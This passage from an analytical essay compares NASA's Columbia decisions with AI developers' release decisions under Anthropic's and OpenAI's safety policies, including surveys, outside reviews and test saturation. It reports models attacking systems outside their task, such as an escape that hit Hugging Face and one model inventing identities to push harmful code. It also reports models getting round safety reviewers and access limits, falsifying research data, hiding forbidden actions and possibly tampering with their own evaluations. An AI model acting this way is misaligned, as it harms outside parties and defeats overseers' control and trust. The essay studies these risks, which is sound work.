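| Crater's output | Penetration deeper than the tile |
| Engineers' judgement | Serious tile damage possible, but no burn-through expected |
| Title of the slide | Test data indicate that the predictions are conservative |
| McCormack's summary | Significant tile damage possible, no burn-through indicated, much uncertainty about the foam's size, location and angle |
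| Ham's restatement | No danger to the flight, perhaps repairs after landing |

McCormack mentioned uncertainty about the foam but not about the model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers never fully presented the assumptions and uncertainty in their analysis of the front edge. Ham then left out McCormack's uncertainty about the foam in her restatement.

The engineers did not give a probability of burn-through either. "No burn-through indicated" could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in twenty, and a manager willing to accept only the lower risk could not have told which it was.

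Some managers had reached their conclusion before Boeing's analysts began work. According to a log entry from 17 January, senior managers had little concern and saw no need to work on the problem over the holiday weekend, which the analysts worked through anyway.

### Schedule pressure and the burden of proof

Ham's first recorded discussion of the strike, on 21 January, was largely about whether NASA had had good reasons to keep flying after earlier foam losses. If those reasons were flawed, NASA's rules required it to fix the foam problem before the next launch, which was due in about a month and which Ham was to help manage. That could have delayed an important part of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that her attention had already shifted from the danger to Columbia to the consequences for later flights. This is an inference about her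 motives, though the transcript supports it.

Ham also said that there was not much anyone could do about the damage. This belief made the uncertainty seem unimportant. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Let q be the probability that photographs would reveal fatal damage, and r the probability that a rescue or repair would then succeed. With seven people on board, the photographs would save an average of

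7 × q × r lives.

If q is 5% and r is 20%, the expected benefit is 0.07 lives, which is large for a few photographs. But if r is zero, the photographs are worth nothing to the crew, however high q is. NASA later studied the possibilities at the request of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) describes a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis as challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. r was another number that managers treated as known, although nobody had studied a rescue during the flight.

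Engineers and managers made three requests for photographs. On 22 January Ham cancelled the approach to the Defense Department after finding nobody who would say that the photographs were a requirement. The engineers could not easily show that they were, because they needed the photographs to find out how serious the damage was. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally made people prove that it was safe.

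This reversal had been developing for years. The shuttle's original design rules prohibited the fuel tank from shedding any foam, because even light pressure from a thumbnail could mark some parts of the heat shield. But shuttles shed foam and still came home, and managers came to regard it as a maintenance problem. By the fifth day of Columbia's flight, a log included a comparison of the debris to a piece that had come off the tank on an earlier mission and hit a booster rocket, not a wing.

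A few safe landings are weak evidence of safety. Investigators later counted six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank, including two that NASA had not known about, and all six had landed safely. If each such loss had a probability x of destroying the shuttle, the chance of six safe landings would be (1 − x)⁶, which is still 5% when x is 39%. Six safe landings therefore could not rule out even a very high risk, though engineers had other reasons to think the risk was lower than that.

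### Is the comparison fair?

Unlike a statistical risk score, Crater was an engineering formula that predicted a depth, not a probability, and it came from impact tests rather than the records of thousands of similar cases. This difference matters because a court can check how often defendants with a given score were arrested, whereas nobody had a set of shuttles hit by foam of this size. But Patriot's icons did not come with a probability either. In both cases, people had to decide how far to trust the output of a fixed procedure without knowing its error rate in the conditions they faced. In a NASA history volume (2006), Brown argues that Boeing's engineers did not know Crater's limits because computers had made the calculation less transparent, which can also happen with a statistical score.

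A better objection is that Columbia is not a clear case of discounting. Crater's alarming prediction was about tiles, and the fatal hole was in a carbon panel, so the accident did not confirm the prediction. The engineers may even have given it about the weight it deserved. Their mistake was to treat a doubtful warning as reassurance. The model for the carbon panels is a clearer example of discounting, since it predicted penetration at 21 degrees and the engineers explained the prediction away.

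Hindsight makes both groups look worse. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this obvious hindsight bias. Accident investigators also rarely examine cases where the same behaviour worked, such as the Patriot crews' engagements of nine ballistic missiles, or the launches before which engineers may have been right to think that Crater overestimated damage.

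Still, some of the criticism does not depend on knowing the outcome. Engineers asked for photographs of Columbia while it was in orbit. Hawley warned in a 1992 working paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. But the investigator read it after the accidents, and nobody has counted the similar warnings about other systems that were not followed by accidents.

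The amount of time available also explains less than it seems to. The Patriot crew had a minute, but the Army had spent more than a decade deciding how much its crews should trust the system. Columbia's managers had two weeks and could have obtained photographs, which would have been more informative than any further argument about Crater. NASA's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day of the flight, but it met on only five days.

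## Anthropic's decisions on Claude models when tests stopped discriminating

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on many of the company's tests of dangerous abilities that the tests no longer showed how capable the models were, a condition called saturation. Crater's prediction for Columbia had been similarly hard to interpret, because nobody had tested Crater on debris as large as the foam that hit the shuttle. Anthropic still had to decide whether to release each model, and it relied increasingly on surveys of its own staff, trends in past scores and the impressions of the people in charge.

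### Who decides, and under what policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 with a system card, a document in which a developer publishes test results and its reasons for a release. In it, Anthropic explained how it had applied the policy. According to Anthropic, teams responsible for biology, cybersecurity and automated research tested the model and reported their findings, and a separate internal team then criticised those findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

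At that time, the policy set thresholds, and Anthropic had to have particular safeguards in place if a model crossed one. To show that a model was below a threshold, the company used "rule-out" tests, with tasks easier than the dangerous ability. A model that failed them almost certainly lacked the ability.

A test for a dangerous ability is reassuring only when the model fails it. Suppose every model with the ability would pass. If only 5% of models without it would also pass, a pass multiplies by 20 the odds that the model has the ability, which is a serious warning. As models improve in general, that share rises towards 100% and a pass becomes uninformative. A committee can't treat a pass on a saturated test as proof of danger, but it has lost the reassurance that a failure used to give.

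Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, a few weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. The company must still address whether a model has crossed certain thresholds, but the emphasis has moved to the company's overall risk assessment. Under the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

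An overall assessment is closer to what a committee needs, because it is an attempt to judge p, the probability of harm, whereas the old thresholds worked more like ready-made recommendations. It also leaves more to the committee's discretion. Anthropic usually states its conclusions in phrases such as "low" or "very low but not negligible", and two readers could agree with the same phrase while having very different probabilities in mind.

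The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. In the cut-off D/(D + L), this argument would increase D, the harm from holding back, and so raise the risk that a company should accept. The argument may be right, but every developer can make it at the same time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that the company can at least use the new reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably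 high, even if it goes ahead.

The same two people still decide, and afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. Those bodies have to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

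### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, the hardest judgement concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. This ability worries Anthropic because AI that does AI research could speed up progress until safety work cannot keep pace.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for this threshold. One test was to speed up a piece of software, and Anthropic had judged a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools. Yet on an older test for a lower threshold, which Anthropic already treated as met, it solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 programming problems, just under the pass mark of 22.5. The scores evidently did not measure the intended abilities well.

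Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out the threshold, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether, within three months and with better tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it.

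The company then contacted the last five, some of whose answers had looked inconsistent. For example, a respondent might rate the model as a likely replacement but doubt that it could handle a week-long task with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

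Anthropic had good reason to check surprising answers, but it checked them in only one direction. Suppose that four of the 16 really think replacement is likely, and that a quarter of each camp ticks the wrong box. Six people will then have ticked "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts those six, the three mistaken ones correct themselves and the count falls to three, one below the true figure, because nobody contacts the person who wrongly ticked "unlikely". The caseworkers in Douglas County similarly looked for faults only in scores that contradicted their own view.

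In this example, one-sided checking lowers the count only from four to three. For the count to fall from five to zero, either all five respondents must really have misunderstood the question or changed their minds, or some of them must have felt pressure to give a different answer. Anthropic had not set a pass mark for the survey in advance, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of its research. Five out of 16 might not have met that standard, so the company could have published the original answers and argued that they supported the same conclusion.

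### Why "unlikely" is not "very low"

The least worrying answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at one in a million.

Let a be the probability that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and h the probability of a catastrophe if it could. Through this route, the probability of harm is

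p = a × h.

Take the earlier illustration, with its cut-off of just under 1%. The survey is consistent with every row of this table:

| Chance that the model could replace a researcher (a) | Highest chance of catastrophe (h) that keeps p below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 49% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% |

If staff had put a at 1%, the committee would hardly have needed to know h. If they thought it was 49%, the case for release depended almost entirely on showing that h was below 2%, which the survey did not ask about. The value of h may well have been that low, since replacing a junior researcher is very different from causing a catastrophe and the model had safeguards. But the evidence for a very low risk would then have to come from those facts rather than the 16 survey answers.

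The unanimous answers after the follow-up don't help much either. If 17% of all technical staff would have answered "likely", a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them, since (1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. More importantly, that percentage measures how many people hold an opinion, not how probable each of them thinks the outcome is. A thousand people who each put the chance at 40% would also have all answered "unlikely".

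Anthropic wrote that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and that some staff thought Opus 4.6 could cross it with more powerful tools. It did not claim that the survey settled the matter, and it responded by reducing how much depended on the answer. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which was already in place, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. It published such a case, called a Sabotage Risk Report, on 10 February, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. This illustrates Elkan's point that it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. An error in the survey would have mattered far more if the company had used the survey to avoid the extra work.

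The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected strongly to the reliance on a staff survey and thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, but he agreed that Anthropic could release the model with the safeguards it had chosen.

Anthropic also changed a warning threshold in a biology trial in which people with doctorates used the model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. In earlier rounds, the company would have treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model had to be more helpful to trigger the warning. Opus 4.6's result was 6.6, above both thresholds, so the change made no difference. By contrast, the engineers who raised the angle at which they thought Columbia's wing panels could withstand foam did so after seeing a result that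 the old limit would have flagged.

### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic repeated the survey result in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, to support the claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the evidence that spring. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the claim probably true but inadequately supported.

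METR considered the wide "<50%" option a significant problem and suggested adding an option for below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also criticised wording that could have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable. The survey's opening told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had already made it doubt that people can judge such effects on their own work. People would probably find it even harder to predict what a model could do with tools that did not exist yet.

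Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted for follow-ups had never directly answered the threshold question, because this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, though METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

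METR's other objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. One was that an AI system could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other sciences. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it.

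METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release. METR had tested the model itself, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other measurements, which helped but were not enough by themselves.

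The public record was a good reason to believe in May that Opus 4.6 was safe, but Anthropic could not have used it in February. A company learns something about whether a release was a mistake after releasing a model, just as a judge does after releasing a defendant. If the public record has to make up for weak evidence at the time of the decision, the next committee will also have to decide on weak evidence, this time about a more capable model.

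Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use that right or redact anything. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and hoped to move to reviews that a company could redact but not veto.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suspected that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a new precaution, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. The review was successful, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

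A day is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If testers ran 10,000 tasks and saw no seriously harmful action, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3 in 10,000. A company that then gave the model a million tasks could still see up to 300 such actions. The bad behaviour that Anthropic reports is mostly rare. Its models occasionally took clearly forbidden actions, and in even rarer cases seemed to hide them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and describes that standard of care as insufficient for more capable models.

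The evidence on automated research was even harder to use than it had been for Opus 4.6. This table compares the two models:

| Evidence | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in the software test with standard tools (300-fold counts as 40 hours of expert work) | 190-fold | 399-fold |
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | about 100%, with up to 30 attempts at each | 100%, at the first attempt |
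| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Staff who at first thought it could replace a junior researcher, or might within three months | 5 of 16 | 5 of 18 |

In the second survey, one person thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. The comparison between the surveys is rough because the people and questions were not identical. Still, the initial answers barely changed, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a much larger advance than most earlier models. The survey may not have distinguished the two models much better than the saturated tests it replaced.

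Anthropic acknowledged that it was relying on subjective judgement. The main factor was that the company had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer reached this view by talking to employees and observing their work. The company also published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished making some code faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of the same code to get a lucky measurement. The examples show convincingly that the model lacked a good researcher's judgement on those occasions, but they don't show how often this happened, because Anthropic went looking for failures.

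The company also used an index combining many benchmarks to track how fast its models were improving. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The policy concerned a doubling caused by AI's own contribution to research, so Anthropic had to explain why the acceleration did not count as such a doubling.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that the people involved credited the main advances to human research. The company called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It also pointed out that the recent rise in the index reflected work done with earlier models and could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later ones. For the same reason, the index is not grounds for reassurance about Mythos Preview.

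Another reason can be put into numbers. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Suppose progress rises as a constant power e of productivity. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double it, then

40ᵉ = 2, so e ≈ 0.19.

A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4⁰·¹⁹, or about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the speed of progress. Anthropic has good reason to think e is well below 1, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. But the conclusion depends on an estimate of e that nobody outside Anthropic could check, and on the kind of productivity ratings that METR distrusts.

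When staff claimed that the model had made a major discovery, Anthropic investigated and found that its contribution was real but smaller than claimed. Anthropic acknowledged that this investigation was also selective, because it had examined only the positive claims.

### A restriction that the policy did not require

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's skill at hacking. The model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written programs to exploit them. In a test by an outside organisation, it also completed a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and limited them to defensive security work. The policy has no formal threshold for hacking, and Anthropic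 stated that the policy had not required the restriction.

The existing hacking tests would have been a poor basis for this decision because Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly everything in Cybench. A committee that looked only at that score would have seen little difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The difference was much clearer when Anthropic asked the models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a later version of the task with some of the browser's defences removed.

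So saturated tests do not always lead a company to release a model. Here, people looked beyond an uninformative score, found evidence of danger and accepted a restriction that no rule required. The episode also supports the move away from fixed thresholds, since a committee that held models back only for reasons listed in its policy could have released this one. But discretion also lets a committee be more permissive. Anthropic used it cautiously when working attacks on real software made the danger easy to demonstrate, but nobody could demonstrate as clearly that a model was about to double the speed of AI research.

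For later models, Anthropic could also compare a new model with one it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Such a comparison is reasonable and saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over.

### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic increasingly uses its models to help assess its models. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to find bugs in the software that tested it and to analyse the results. They also tried out using Claude to compare results across models, which revealed faults in the grading and showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules of one task. People had found the same rule-breaking in an earlier model by reading its transcripts.

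Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand. It thought the risk from Opus 4.6 was small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This argument is somewhat circular, because some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped run. Anthropic's other argument, that its usual training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, does not have this problem.

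Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". How much a committee should rely on such a review depends on what it finds. If a model points out a gap in the argument, people can check whether the gap is there, whatever the model's motives. Approval is harder to use, because a model hiding bad intentions would approve of a sound assessment, as a trustworthy model would. If both would approve equally often, approval is no evidence that the model is trustworthy.

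A model with no bad intentions may also overlook the same flaws as the people who wrote the assessment, or as other models that took part in it. Suppose the writers miss one serious flaw in five, and the reviewer independently misses one in five. Together they miss 4%. If the reviewer instead misses half of the flaws the writers missed, together they miss 10%. A committee that wrongly assumed independence would therefore expect 4% of serious flaws to go unnoticed when the true figure was 10%. The July version of the policy has a stricter recommendation for companies whose AI can automate research, which is to carefully analyse the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

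### Measuring a doubling

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR examined two sections of the report anyway.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. Reassurance based on limited capability is fragile, because each new model is meant to be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version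 of the report, and the company again had a right of veto, which it did not use. By then it had announced that future evaluators would have access to more information.

METR had much more access for its second review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's index, the recent rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

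These figures matter because, under its current policy, Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and it is plausible that AI's own work accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

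The public statement was defensible if the best estimate was below 2. But a reader would probably have taken it to mean that the company was well below that figure, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

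No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. Reading METR's interval for the index loosely as a range of probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. By the formula D/(D + L), a company should then act as if it had crossed the threshold whenever missing a real doubling (L) would be more than 1.5 times as bad as taking precautions too early (D). It is hard to argue for a lower ratio with stakes like these, so it mattered little whether the best estimate was above or below 2.

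Early in November Anthropic stated in documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, given METR's findings and the wording of the policy, the company had apparently crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Giving this basis also means that Anthropic has not accepted that its earlier statement about a factor of 2 was wrong.

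The company must now get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model meeting the threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. It does not have to stop development, but it commits to delaying development as needed if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

METR's own investigation shows that outsiders may still have to take a lot on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company worried about a race. But METR also reported that much of the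 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Outside testers also have trouble finding tests that are hard enough. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

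## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

One of OpenAI's tests also stopped being useful in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in a set of hacking exercises. The company built a new test, concluded that the model had reached the most dangerous level in its safety policy, and released the model with extra safeguards on 3 September. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in testing.

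### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in cyberattack if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt development until it had specified the safeguards for Critical models.

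OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score, chosen in advance, that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as testing by experts. The group also considers how good the tests were, so it does not rely on the scores alone. If it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions.

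The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision. The board is therefore the strongest formal check on leadership, but it depends largely on the company for information.

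TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which did much of this work, at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. Those staff report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

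TNW points out that nobody below Jain may now see all the risks together, and that the people judging a model work in the teams that build it. It also argues that a central team's warnings are easy to ignore, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers can get a problem fixed. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI still reached an inconvenient conclusion about Astra within days, but it had not said who made that decision.

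### Four weeks in August

OpenAI was already under pressure over an accident in which its models broke out of a test environment during one of its own hacking evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. The dates below come from OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

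| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
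| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI was being cautious when it acted on "cannot rule out". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, states that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not show that the model was under it.

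It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own policy on Critical models. The 2025 framework lists security controls for High models, but for Critical models it says only that development should halt until OpenAI has specified a standard. In August the company paused part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the standard, or that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. But it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described the update as a future step, and neither of its September announcements mentions a new version.

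OpenAI therefore had to write much of the standard for a Critical model and decide whether Astra met it within the same four weeks, when it already knew which model it wanted to release. In OpenAI's defence, it would have been hard to write a good standard for abilities that no model had yet shown, and the new controls were expensive. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

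### A fresh test after a perfect score

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data may have included the test's problems or answers (contamination), in which case some or all of the score could have reflected memory rather than skill.

OpenAI then built another version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. These flaws had become public more recently. Astra turned many more of them into working attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done. Twenty problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be

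√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

But during the test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. It could hardly have memorised those, so finding them was better evidence of skill than any score on the other 20.

Experts next tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI still had to extrapolate from two, and did so in the cautious direction.

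OpenAI doubted its benchmark and got new evidence, which was a better response to an uninformative result than NASA's in 2003. The NASA engineers who doubted Crater's prediction relied on their own judgement, and managers never got the photographs that could have shown the damage.

### Why the inside and outside tests disagreed

OpenAI had to consider both people who might misuse Astra and actions that Astra might take on its own. The second part of the decision was harder. One successful attack in testing proves that a model can attack, but testing can't prove that it will never attack without being asked, however many runs go well.

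On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of adversarial hacking prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other defences, such as software that detects misuse and restrictions on suspicious accounts, would stop some of them. The calculation shows why the company needed those defences as well as a model that usually refuses.

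The table below gives the main results on Astra's own behaviour from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card includes findings from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI ran the tests in the first three rows with the models reasoning for as long as they could.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
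|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked systems outside its assigned task during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
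| Attacked outside targets when the instructions did not mention the internet | AISI | Not given | 12% |
| Attacked outside targets when the instructions ruled out the internet | AISI | Not given | 0.4% |

OpenAI designed the third test after the Hugging Face attack. It used the hardest problems from the evaluation that had led to the attack and hid a second, easier prize in the surrounding computer system. A well-behaved model should leave that system alone, even if it repeatedly fails at the assigned problem. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it had plenty of reason to cheat, but it never attacked the surrounding system.

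AISI also gave Astra hard hacking problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so no real system was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra did something malicious outside the task, such as inventing identities to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. The true rate for this set-up is probably between 9% and 15%. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

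These results are consistent with each other. OpenAI planted two targets for Astra in the test's own infrastructure, while AISI gave it access to an entire simulated internet. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the company wanted to see whether the effect would generalise to a new situation. It seems to have done so in OpenAI's test, but only partly in AISI's. AISI's second result also shows how easily a test can miss a rare behaviour. If the true rate is 0.4%, a test of 250 runs has about a 37% chance of missing the behaviour entirely, since 0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37.

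Clear instructions made a large difference, but ordinary users will not think to list everything an AI should leave alone. AISI looked at a group of runs in which out-of-scope behaviour was more likely, and Astra considered the limits of its task in all of them. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

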